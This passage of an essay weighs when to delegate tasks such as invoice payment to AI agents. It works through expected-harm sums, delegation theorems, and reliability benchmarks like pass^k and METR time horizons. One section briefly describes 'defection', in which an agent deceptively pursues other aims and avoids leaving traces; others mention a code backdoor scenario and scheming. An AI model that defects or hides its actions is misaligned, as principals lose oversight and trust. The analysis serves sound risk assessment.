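| Runaway batch of duplicate payments | 1 in 50,000 | $40,000 | $0.80 |
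| Total | | | $2.90 |

The agent handles the remaining 98.948% of invoices correctly, so the expected benefit is 0.98948 × $4, or $3.96. Subtracting $2.90 leaves a net gain of $1.06 per invoice, or about $10,600 a year. The company should use the agent if it believes these figures.

Suppose that the runaway batch really happens once in 10,000 invoices. Its contribution to the expected harm rises from $0.80 to $4.00, which raises the total from $2.90 to $6.10. The expected benefit is still $3.96, so the company loses $2.14 per invoice, or about $21,400 a year.

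The agent's success rate has barely changed, from 98.948% to 98.940%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 98.9% in both cases. But the average damage per failure has risen from about $276 to about $575. In Coleman's terms, this raises the threshold from 98.6% to 99.3%, so the agent goes from just above it to just below it. The company therefore needs to know more than the success rate to decide whether to use the agent.

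### The probability that decides the answer

Failures other than the runaway batch could also reverse the result. For each of the three failures, the table below gives the rate that would reduce the net gain to zero if the other two rates stayed the same.

| Way of failing | Assumed rate | Rate at which the gain disappears | Increase needed | Expected cases in 10,000 invoices at the assumed rate |
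|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 | 2.7 times | 100 |
| Unrecovered payment to a wrong account | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,170 | 1.7 times | 5 |
| Runaway batch | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 21,500 | 2.3 times | 0.2 |

The margins for the three rates are similar, but the company knows least about the rate of runaway batches. It will see enough small errors in a few months to know whether their rate is nearer 1% or 2.7%. It may never have seen a runaway batch, so its estimate of 1 in 50,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of five, which is enough to change whether the agent is worth using.

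An estimate as wide as "somewhere between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000" can still favor one choice. If the company considers both ends of that range equally likely, it expects to lose an average of 54 cents per invoice, because it would lose more at the pessimistic rate than it would gain at the optimistic one. Even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic rate is enough to eliminate the expected gain.

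The same difficulty arises in tasks other than invoices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes probability as harder to estimate than severity, partly because two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that harmful actions are rare and that attackers work to make past rates obsolete. The reinsurer Gen Re considers an extreme case, a hidden backdoor in code that an AI system recommends to many insured firms. It holds that nobody can estimate the probability of this and that an insurer can state only the maximum loss, which is $8 billion for 4,000 policies of $2 million each.

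The company may be in a similar position with its runaway batch, but it can still use the sum without knowing the true rate. It can check whether it has good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 21,500, and treat the $1.06 as a guess if it doesn't.

### Accidents and defection

The Delegation Risk framework also divides the sum into accidents and defection. *Risk Decomposition* defines an accident as a failure to achieve the intended goal, such as a bug or an invented citation. Defection means the system is in effect pursuing something other than the principal's interests, whether through deliberate deception or because training gave it the wrong objective. This is close to betrayal in the narrow sense.

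The framework's worked example is a research assistant with three parts: one summarises papers, one puts code into use, and a coordinator gives the other two their instructions. Their expected harm divides like this:

| Part | Accidents | Defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $130 | $20 | $150 |
| Code deployer | $1,030 | $70 | $1,100 |
| Coordinator | $116 | $404 | $520 |
| Whole system | $1,276 | $494 | $1,770 |

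Splitting the expected harm into accidents and defection doesn't change the total, so a principal who is only deciding whether to rely on the agent today can skip the split. It becomes useful when conditions change. For example, if the vendor replaces the model with a more capable one, accidents will probably become rarer, but defection may not, because a more capable system could also be better at pursuing the wrong aim and hiding it. The two also require different evidence, because accidents leave traces in logs and tests, while a defecting system might avoid leaving them.

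Writing down the harms also helps a principal avoid spending money on the wrong failure. The code deployer might put malicious code into use, a $1 million disaster that contributes $100 to the total expected harm. *Delegation Risk* adds a checker that stops 99% of such cases, which reduces that contribution to $1. The checker does nothing about ordinary buggy code, which still contributes $1,000. The page gives the system's new total as $671, but its own figures add up to $1,671.

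The proportions are guesses, as *Risk Decomposition* says, and the examples for its categories don't include an outsider who plants instructions for the agent to follow. For the invoice agent, "payment to a wrong account" covers both misread account numbers and fraud. The company should give these separate rows as soon as it has any evidence about either, because a better model might halve the misreadings without reducing fraud.

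### The cost of turning the agent down

Coleman's principal decides before handing anything over. In practice, someone often has to decide later, when the agent has already prepared a payment and is waiting for approval. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, model this choice. Let P be the person's belief that the agent's decision will meet the contract, in the sense of the behaviour she expects. Accepting brings a positive utility U₊ if it does and a negative utility U₋ if it doesn't. Rejecting brings a penalty C. She accepts when

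P × U₊ + (1 − P) × U₋ > −C

Writing G for U₊ and L for the size of U₋ gives PG − (1 − P)L > −C, and therefore

P > (L − C) / (G + L)

This is Coleman's threshold with C subtracted from the loss. When rejecting costs nothing, the two are the same.

Suppose the invoice agent has prepared a payment and the company has already paid the $1 fee. If the company rejects the payment, the clerk has to do the work anyway and the fee is wasted, so C is $1. With an average damage of $276, the threshold falls from 98.6% to 98.2%. An agent that succeeds 98.4% of the time isn't worth hiring, but if it has already prepared a payment, the company does better to accept it.

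The effect can be much larger. If the company has dismissed its clerk and an outside bookkeeper charges $50 more than she did, C rises to $51, including the wasted fee, and the threshold falls to about 80%. The agent is no more reliable than before, but the company has made it more expensive to refuse the agent. It should count that cost when it first decides whether to hand over the work.

Zahedi and colleagues tested a different part of their framework by having 123 people rate their trust in a robot before and after watching a video of it at work. Ratings rose when the robot lifted a heavy block, and they fell when it failed to. They also rose when the robot succeeded by a needlessly roundabout route, although the researchers had expected them to fall. This is evidence about how beliefs affect trust ratings, but the researchers didn't test whether people accept or reject an agent's decisions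 according to the formula.

### Mistakes that change the answer

Alice overstates the benefit of hiring Bob if she compares it with doing nothing. She subtracts his $50 fee and the $30 expected loss from the buyer's $1,000, and values the arrangement at $920. But she could also collect the $1,000 by delivering the gem herself. If her own time would cost $70 and she would never lose the gem, she would make $930, so hiring Bob leaves her $10 worse off.

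An estimate of expected harm can leave out harm to other people. Suppose that for one invoice in 1,000, the agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger and the supplier loses $2,000. This adds $2.00 per invoice to the expected harm, nearly twice the company's net gain, but it may not appear in the company's accounts. On a purely self-interested reading of Coleman's condition, the company can ignore this harm unless the supplier sues or leaves. Self-interest seems a poor reason to ignore it, since the supplier never agreed to the risk. The company could list such harms separately, so that readers can see whether the agent is worth using only because someone else bears the loss.

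Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, an AI evaluation method that nobody has yet tested in practice. Organisations using it would record who each harm affects, how severe it is and whether anyone can reverse it. The method also covers harm that occurs when the system works as intended. For example, an agent that correctly pays every invoice on the day it arrives could leave the company unable to pay wages on Friday, a harm that would not appear in a list of the agent's errors.

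**Counting a check twice.** Suppose the 1% rate of small errors comes from a trial in which staff read the agent's log every day. If the company then halves the rate because staff will be reading the log, it counts the same check twice and understates the expected harm by 30 cents per invoice. The company could also count the check's benefit but forget the $2 for supervision, which would make the net gain appear to be $3.04 instead of $1.06.

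**Pricing irreversible harm at the cost of a repair.** *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* breaks reversibility into the chance of detecting a harm and the chance of remedying it once detected. Suppose one payment in 1,400 goes to a wrong account, the company notices 60% of these in time, and the bank can recall half of those. The company recovers 30% of the misdirected payments, which leaves one invoice in 2,000 with a permanent loss. If it mistakenly prices each of those losses at $60, the cost of the emails and the recall request, their share of the expected harm per invoice falls from $1.50 to 3 cents and the net gain appears to be $2.53. The same mistake is easy to make with data. Xu and colleagues cite coding agents that deleted companies' live databases with a single action, and pricing that harm at the cost of a new database would leave out the lost records.

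### When the average is the wrong guide

The expected-harm sum is an average, so it is a good guide for a principal who can absorb the losses. Suppose losing $40,000 at once would close a company worth $200,000 to its owner. A runaway batch then does $200,000 of damage. At 1 in 50,000, it adds $4.00 of expected harm per invoice, and the net falls from +$1.06 to −$2.14, as it did when the batch was five times as likely. Over 10,000 invoices, the chance of at least one such batch is 1 − 0.99998^10,000, or about 18%. An owner who counted only the $40,000 would accept that risk every year for an expected net benefit of about $10,600.

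A possible loss can also deserve more weight than its average, even if it wouldn't be ruinous. Someone who is risk-averse will accept a lower average to reduce the chance of a bad result. In *Delegation Accounting*, Alice can pay $40 to insure the gem against an expected loss of $30. This lowers her average profit from $920 to $910, but it also lowers the most she can lose from $1,000 to $90. The insurance is probably worth buying if she needs the $1,000 for rent, but a dealer who sends out hundreds of gems a year could reasonably decline it.

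Handling a large number of invoices protects the dealer only if the losses are largely independent. If a company runs the same agent in fifty offices, one faulty update could cause a runaway batch in all of them on the same day. The average cost per invoice could be the same as with fifty unrelated failures, but the company would have to pay $2 million at once.

For this reason, Srivastava wants a separate figure, the "stressed loss", for any system with severe or irreversible consequences or with authority to act at scale. It is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and it needs no probability. The organisation only has to decide whether it could withstand that loss, but it has to do so even when the average outcome is favourable. It seems right for the invoice company to check this first too. If it couldn't survive losing $40,000 in a week, it should refuse the arrangement or change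 its terms before it calculates the average gain or loss per invoice.

Srivastava also holds that some harms don't belong in the sum, because an organisation may not break a categorical prohibition for business benefit. A payment to a firm under sanctions is a plausible example. Taken literally, this would rule out any agent with no limits on whom it can pay, since its chance of paying such a firm is never zero. To observe the prohibition and still use the agent, a company needs a block on those payments that works whatever the agent does.

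## Choosing how much to hand over: one task, a class of tasks, or everything

The expected gain of $1.06 per invoice is a reason to let the agent pay invoices, but not to let it run payroll or negotiate with suppliers, because those jobs have different benefits and can fail in different ways. The company could repeat the calculation for each new job, but it often has to grant authority before it knows which decisions will come up. In those cases, it has to judge a range of decisions at once.

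Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when granting such authority makes sense. They start from the fact that people already delegate to others whose aims differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. Their model has three factors:

- Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs come to the truth, for example about whether an invoice duplicates an earlier one.
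- Match of values is how closely the agent's aims fit the principal's. An agent that puts paying on time above everything else is a poor match for a company that is withholding payment over a dispute.
- Reach is the range of actions and situations open to the agent. An agent that can borrow on a credit line has more reach than one that can only draw on a single bank account.

In Coleman's terms, accuracy and values affect the probability of success, while reach also affects the gain and the loss.

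### Handing over every decision

Consider an agent that has the same aims as the principal and differs only in what it believes. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper about deferring to experts, ask when someone should give such an expert power of attorney, meaning that she would let it make any decision at all for her. They prove that she should do so exactly when she has "total trust" in its estimates. For every quantity X and every number t, learning that the expert expects X to be at least t must lead her to expect at least t as well:

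E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

The left side is the principal's expectation of X after she learns the condition to the right of the bar. Dorst and colleagues also prove that she totally trusts the expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

In an example adapted from Herrmann and colleagues, a company receives an invoice that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be genuine or a duplicate. If the invoice is genuine, the agent is 80% sure that it is, and if it is a duplicate, the agent is 90% sure of that. The company gains 1 by handling the invoice correctly and loses 1 by handling it wrongly. On its own, the company can only guess, so it gains 0 on average. The agent always considers the correct answer more likely, so handing over the decision is worth 1.

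The agent is 80% sure only when the invoice is genuine, so a company that learns the agent is 80% sure should be certain the invoice is genuine. Total trust allows this because it requires only that the company be at least as confident as the agent. An older principle, which philosophers call Reflection, would require the company to be exactly 80% sure.

If total trust fails, there is some decision that the principal should keep. Suppose that when an agent expects a supplier's offer to save at least $10, the company, on learning this, expects it to save only $6. The agent must choose between the offer and a certain saving of $8, and its estimates are always either at least $10 or below $8. It takes the offer when its estimate is high, which saves the company $6 on average, and takes the $8 otherwise. The company would do better to keep the decision and take the $8 every time.

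Total trust is also stricter than trusting the agent's answers to yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a principal passes the test for the probability of every event but still shouldn't let the expert decide whether to take this gamble:

| State of the world | Principal's probability | Payoff of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 29 |
| 2 | 56% | −3 |
| 3 | 27% | −13 |

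The principal expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The expert may hold any of three sets of opinions, and would expect to gain 0.3, 0.6 or 6.9 by taking it, depending on the set. A company could therefore be right to rely on an agent's judgement of which invoices are genuine but wrong to let the agent choose between payments, since that choice also depends on how much is at stake in each outcome.

### When values may differ

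If the agent's values may differ from the principal's, handing over every decision requires near-complete agreement. Theorem 3.4 in the paper by Herrmann and colleagues concerns what the principal would think if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. She should hand over every decision only if, in each such case, the agent ranks the options as she then would. Formally, for any two acts a and b:

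if E[u(a) | the agent's beliefs and values] > E[u(b) | the agent's beliefs and values], then E_agent[v(a)] > E_agent[v(b)]

Here u is how much an outcome matters to the principal, v is how much it matters to the agent, and E_agent is an average weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The theorem also requires that if the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, the informed principal must think the first is at least as likely as the second.

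The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that is better not handed over. Suppose a supplier has billed the company for goods that never arrived. The company wants to withhold payment, but the agent would rather pay on time. We can then construct a decision with only those two options, where the choice matters only if the agent has the beliefs and values behind the disagreement. In that case the agent pays, so the company would have done better to keep the decision.

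Herrmann and colleagues think this helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI systems. The theorem gives that conclusion less support than it seems to, because it covers every decision anyone could construct. A company that hands over its whole accounts department will face only some of those decisions, and an agent that is wrong about a rare kind of dispute may still be worth having. The theorem matters more to a principal who can't say which decisions will come up, or whose opponents can influence them.

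Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a less strict standard for deferring to AI systems very broadly, including on AI safety research. The systems must not be scheming against the people who rely on them, and must be aligned and competent enough on key tasks, including messy work that is hard to check. A system could meet this standard and still disagree with its principal about many smaller decisions.

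### Handing over a class of decisions

A principal who restricts the range of decisions can tolerate more disagreement with the agent. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with bets on rain in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, the conference version of the same paper. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the principal doesn't yet know its price. She puts the chance of rain at 50%. The agent will put it at either 60% or 40%, but she thinks the agent is much too unsure of itself. If she learned that its figure was 60%, she would be certain of rain, and if 40%, certain of a dry day.

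At a price of 50 cents, she expects to gain nothing by buying. The agent would buy only when it was going to rain, for an average gain of 25 cents. Below 40 cents the agent always buys and above 60 cents it never does, so she does as well as she would alone. Handing over these bets is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and is sometimes better. The two would still disagree if the ticket cost 90 cents and she learned that the agent's figure was 60%, because she would want to buy and the agent would refuse.

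Dorst and colleagues call this kind of reliance local deference. They conjecture that total trust on the question at hand is both necessary and sufficient for local deference, but they had proved only that it is necessary.

When the principal knows roughly which decisions will come up, she can compare how well she and the agent would do across them. Herrmann and colleagues call this context-specific delegation and analyse it for gambles that someone either takes or turns down. An error is taking a gamble that loses or turning down one that would have won, and the resulting loss is the amount lost or missed. If both parties face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's average loss from errors would be no greater than her own, which is equivalent to the agent's average payoff being at least as high as hers.

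In their first worked example, a closed box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal gains or loses that amount if the box is opened, and gets 0 if it stays shut. Opening is worth 2 on average, so if she decides alone, she always opens it. She could instead leave the decision to a helper, who first sees one of the two values that are not in the box. But half the time he values the contents of an opened box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. He opens the box if its average value to him is positive.

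The table gives the principal's payoff in all twelve cases, which are equally likely.

| In the box | Value the helper sees | Payoff if he overvalues by 4 | Payoff if he undervalues by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 11 |

For example, a helper who sees the 8 knows that the box holds −5 or 3. If he overvalues the contents by 4, he values them at −1 or 7, an average of 3, so he opens the box. If he undervalues them by 3, he values them at −8 or 0, an average of −4, so he leaves it shut.

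The payoffs add up to 23, for an average of 23/12, or about 1.92. Acting alone is worth 2.00, so the principal should not delegate. When the helper overvalues the contents, he opens the box every time, so his information makes no difference. When he undervalues them, he opens the box only after seeing the −5, and the principal averages 1.83.

If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut only after seeing the 8, and she would average 14/6, or about 2.33. His misalignment harms her only if it is large enough to change a decision, and any bias between −1.5 and +1 would lead to the same choices.

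Herrmann and colleagues also advise against delegating here, although they give the helper's total gains as 32/12, while the gains from opened boxes in their table add up to 33/12. Their conclusion still holds because the helper's errors lose an average of 21/12, compared with 20/12 for the principal's. Adding up the payoffs directly is useful in other cases too. In a later example, they conclude that the principal should hire a cautious helper for a fee, but the payoffs in their table average a loss of about 2.08, compared with 0 if she never opens the box.

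### When the agent can reach more

Access to more options can reverse the decision about whether to delegate, even if the agent is no better informed. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal faces one of three boxes at random. Their contents average 2, 0 and −1.67, and she leaves the last one shut, so she averages 0.67. A helper with the same beliefs and values faces one of five boxes at random, those three and two more that average 2.5 and 5. He averages 1.90 for her, so she should delegate. She could pay him up to 1.23 per box and still come out ahead, although a fee would give them different interests.

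Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can also make things much worse. Suppose the two extra boxes average −3 instead, or the helper overvalues every opened box by 4. The table gives the principal's average payoff from delegating. Acting alone is worth 0.67 in every case.

| Boxes the helper can face | He shares her values | He overvalues opening by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Her three boxes | 0.67 | 0.11 |
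| Her three and two good ones (2.5 and 5) | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| Her three and two bad ones (−3 each) | 0.40 | −1.13 |

The misaligned helper is worth relying on when the extra boxes are good, but not with only the original three. When the extra boxes are bad, even a helper who shares her values does worse than she would alone, because two times in five he faces one of them and can do no better than leave it shut. The misaligned helper opens those boxes. In an extreme case, a principal could be right to rely on an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, if the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best option.

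When the agent and the principal face different gambles, Herrmann and colleagues compare them by a net score, which is the cost of errors minus the gains from gambles they were right to take. Lower is better. This score can rank them differently from their average payoffs, because it counts a missed gain as a loss. An agent that collects $10 half the time and misses it the other half has a net score of 0. A principal who always collects $1 has a better score, −1, although the agent earns five times as much on average. A company that cares about money should compare the average payoffs.

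Suppose the invoice company considers extending the agent's reach by letting it draw on a credit line, when cash is short, to take suppliers' early-payment discounts. The discounts would save an average of $1.50 per invoice, but a runaway batch could then do $150,000 of damage instead of $40,000. If the chance of a runaway batch is 1 in 50,000, its contribution to expected harm would rise from $0.80 to $3.00, and the net gain per invoice would fall from $1.06 to $0.36. The agent would still be better than the clerk, but the best alternative is now the same agent without the credit line, so the company should refuse the extra reach.

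### Agents without settled beliefs or values

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent has coherent beliefs and stable preferences, and that it always picks the option it expects to be best. They admit that these assumptions rarely hold in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with the context. Their proof includes a "stochastic choice" condition, but it covers only ties between options, whereas a language model may choose differently on different runs even when one option is clearly better.

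They reply that if universal delegation is hard to justify even with transparent, rational agents, it is harder still with opaque ones. A simple example with language models supports this, in which a company asks an agent to choose between keeping $100 and throwing it away. If the agent throws the money away in even one run in a million, the company would do better to make that decision itself, so the agent fails the test for universal delegation. Many companies would be delighted with an agent that reliable, which suggests that the test is too strict to settle how much to hand over.

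The comparison of average payoffs carries over to language models much better, because it requires knowing only how often the agent makes each choice and what happens as a result. Take the informed helper who shares the principal's values and is worth 2.33. If he reverses his decision at random in a fraction q of cases, he is worth 2.33 − 2.67q. At q = 1/8, that equals the 2.00 she gets alone. If he reverses his decision more often than that, she should ignore his information and open the box herself.

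Total trust is harder to apply because it refers to the agent's estimate of a quantity. If a model puts a discount at $8 in one run and $12 in the next, the company has no single estimate to compare with a threshold of $10. The company could average many runs, but it would then have to base its decisions on that average too, rather than on any single run. Theorem 3.4 is hard to apply for a similar reason. It concerns a principal who learns the agent's values, but a model whose choices change with the wording of a request may have no settled values to learn.

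This also affects how far the company can generalise from a good record. If an agent has stable preferences, its choices about invoices are evidence about how it would handle payroll. If its preferences depend on the context, those choices may be poor evidence, and the company should test the agent on payroll before handing that over.

One way to get such evidence is by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues model this as a bandit problem, in which a player learns which slot machine pays best by playing them. Here the two options are acting alone and delegating. In their simulations, they used a standard algorithm that favours whichever option has done better so far, with a bonus for the one it has tried less. It reliably settled on the better option when the payoffs didn't vary much. The researchers caution that learning by trial becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

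If the invoice agent, for example, has a runaway batch once in 10,000 invoices, it loses the company money on average. But about 37% of trials with 10,000 invoices would include no runaway batch and would show an average gain of about $1.86 per invoice. In the other 63%, the company would discover the risk by losing at least $40,000.

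## Estimating ordinary failures: variation between runs and long tasks

The net gain of $1.06 per invoice depends on the company's guesses about how often its agent fails. A trial the company can afford may never include a runaway batch, but it can measure common failures, such as the small errors the company assumed would occur in 1 invoice out of 100. The company learns very little from watching the agent pay one invoice correctly, since an agent that failed half the time would pass that test half the time.

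### Why runs of the same task differ

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software around a model picks each piece of text. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable piece, but runs of the same task can still differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for this, all of which come from the way computers do arithmetic.

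Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would get 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. On a model's server, the order can depend on how many other customers' requests are running. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that word.

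In practice the inputs also change. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that books the right flight for a user who wants to leave on "Friday morning" and the wrong one for another who writes "Friday AM". An agent may also fail after a software update makes a database return the same fields in a different order or write 2025-01-15 as Jan 15, 2025. Repeating one test word for word won't reveal either weakness, so an agent could look perfectly consistent in a company's tests and still fail when the wording or data format changes.

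### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs of a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, eight runs all succeed only 43% of the time, although at least one almost always does. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is useful for someone who can try several times and keep the best result, such as a programmer who can test each version of her code. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is more useful for a company paying invoices, because it can't make each payment several times and keep the best one.

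*AgentWorld* (2026) takes pass^k from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and estimates it from n runs with c successes as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, this puts pass^8 at 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* reads as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 17%. One more success would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. The formula is right on average over many such experiments, but ten runs are too few to say much about eight in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a related point about the matching formula for pass@k, which averages over groups of runs that have already happened and isn't the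 same thing as k future attempts.

Published scores often rest on less evidence than this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, observes that many papers report only the success rate on a first attempt, too often from a single run. OpenAI has reported a stricter figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt could still be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

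### Concentrated and scattered failures

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on the same 100 invoices. The first always pays the same 90 correctly and always fails on the other 10. The second has a 90% chance of success on every invoice.

| | Always fails on the same 10 | Can fail on any of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass^8, averaged over invoices | 90% | 43% |
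| Pass@8, averaged over invoices | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, p̂, and compute (2p̂ − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. They then average over tasks. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the agent is any good.

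The expected harm is the same for both agents if their failures cost the same, but the company can prevent failures that recur on the same kind of invoice. Suppose all the small errors in the company's figures occur on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up 1% of the total. Sending those invoices to the clerk would remove the $0.60 that small errors add to the expected harm and raise the net gain from $1.06 to $1.66 per invoice. Such a rule wouldn't help if the same number of errors fell on invoices at random.

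Real agents show both patterns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of the 13 had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur. In another, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three, so a second attempt never changed the outcome.

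An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures, gives the success rate of the company's agents as 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs the models. Someone who relied on the average would underestimate the agents at monitoring training and overestimate them at writing that code.

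### Reliability across two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to measure these properties in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

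Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, for a total of 825 runs on GAIA and 130 on tau-bench. The researchers then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing the names and formats that the tools used. They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing, and had a language model search the records for broken rules.

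| Dimension | What it covers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still caused trouble for many |
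| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration) and is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination) | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules, and how badly | The newest models broke rules much less often, and severe violations were rare |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The score rose only slightly across models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

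The most common violation on tau-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is directly relevant to an agent that pays invoices. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which would make their payment logs harder to audit. A larger model may not reduce this variation, since smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

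Agents may fail less often than they did two years ago despite these results, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. An agent can become much more accurate without any change in them. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.36, and so does an agent with an 80% chance. Coleman's condition depends on how often the agent succeeds, so a company also needs to know the success rate.

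The study has other limits. It covers only two benchmarks, and on tau-bench a single task makes up almost 4% of the result. It tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it, and a different scaffold might give different results. A language model judged the violations and could have made mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues add that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

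They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without being wrong. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay that way as researchers build harder benchmarks. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can tell where they will fail.

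The point about harder benchmarks matters less to a company with one fixed task. Paying invoices doesn't get harder each year, so agents may become nearly perfect at it. If an agent paid each invoice correctly 99.9% of the time, its outcome consistency would be 0.996, and the company could learn little more from that score. But it would still need to know how the other 0.1% of payments failed. A late payment and a payment to the wrong account lower the success rate equally, but by the company's figures the first costs $60 and the second $3,000.

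### Long tasks

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If all 100 steps of a task have to go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 90% of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 950 steps.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never fixes a mistake. If it fixed half its mistakes, it would complete 61% of the tasks. If all the failed steps fell in the same 1% of tasks, it would complete 99%. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, as when an agent opens the wrong supplier's file and takes every later figure from it. A per-step failure rate therefore isn't enough to predict how an agent will do on a long task.

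METR measures the effect of length directly, with a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Horizons express a task's difficulty as human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, or work on it for much longer than two hours and fail.

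If the agent failed at a constant rate λ per minute of human time, its chance of completing a task of length t would be e^(−λt). The two horizons would then be:

- 50% horizon: ln(2) / λ, or 0.693 / λ
- 80% horizon: ln(1.25) / λ, or 0.223 / λ

If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured gap is larger. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original task set gave 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, compared with the 93 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict.

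Concentrated failures could explain this. If an agent could never do one task in ten, whatever the task's length, and failed at a constant rate on the rest, its 80% horizon would be a fifth of its 50% horizon, close to the ratio for GPT-5. The choice of tasks may matter too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Both of the 80% horizons above fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon greatly.

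### What the newest horizons can tell a principal

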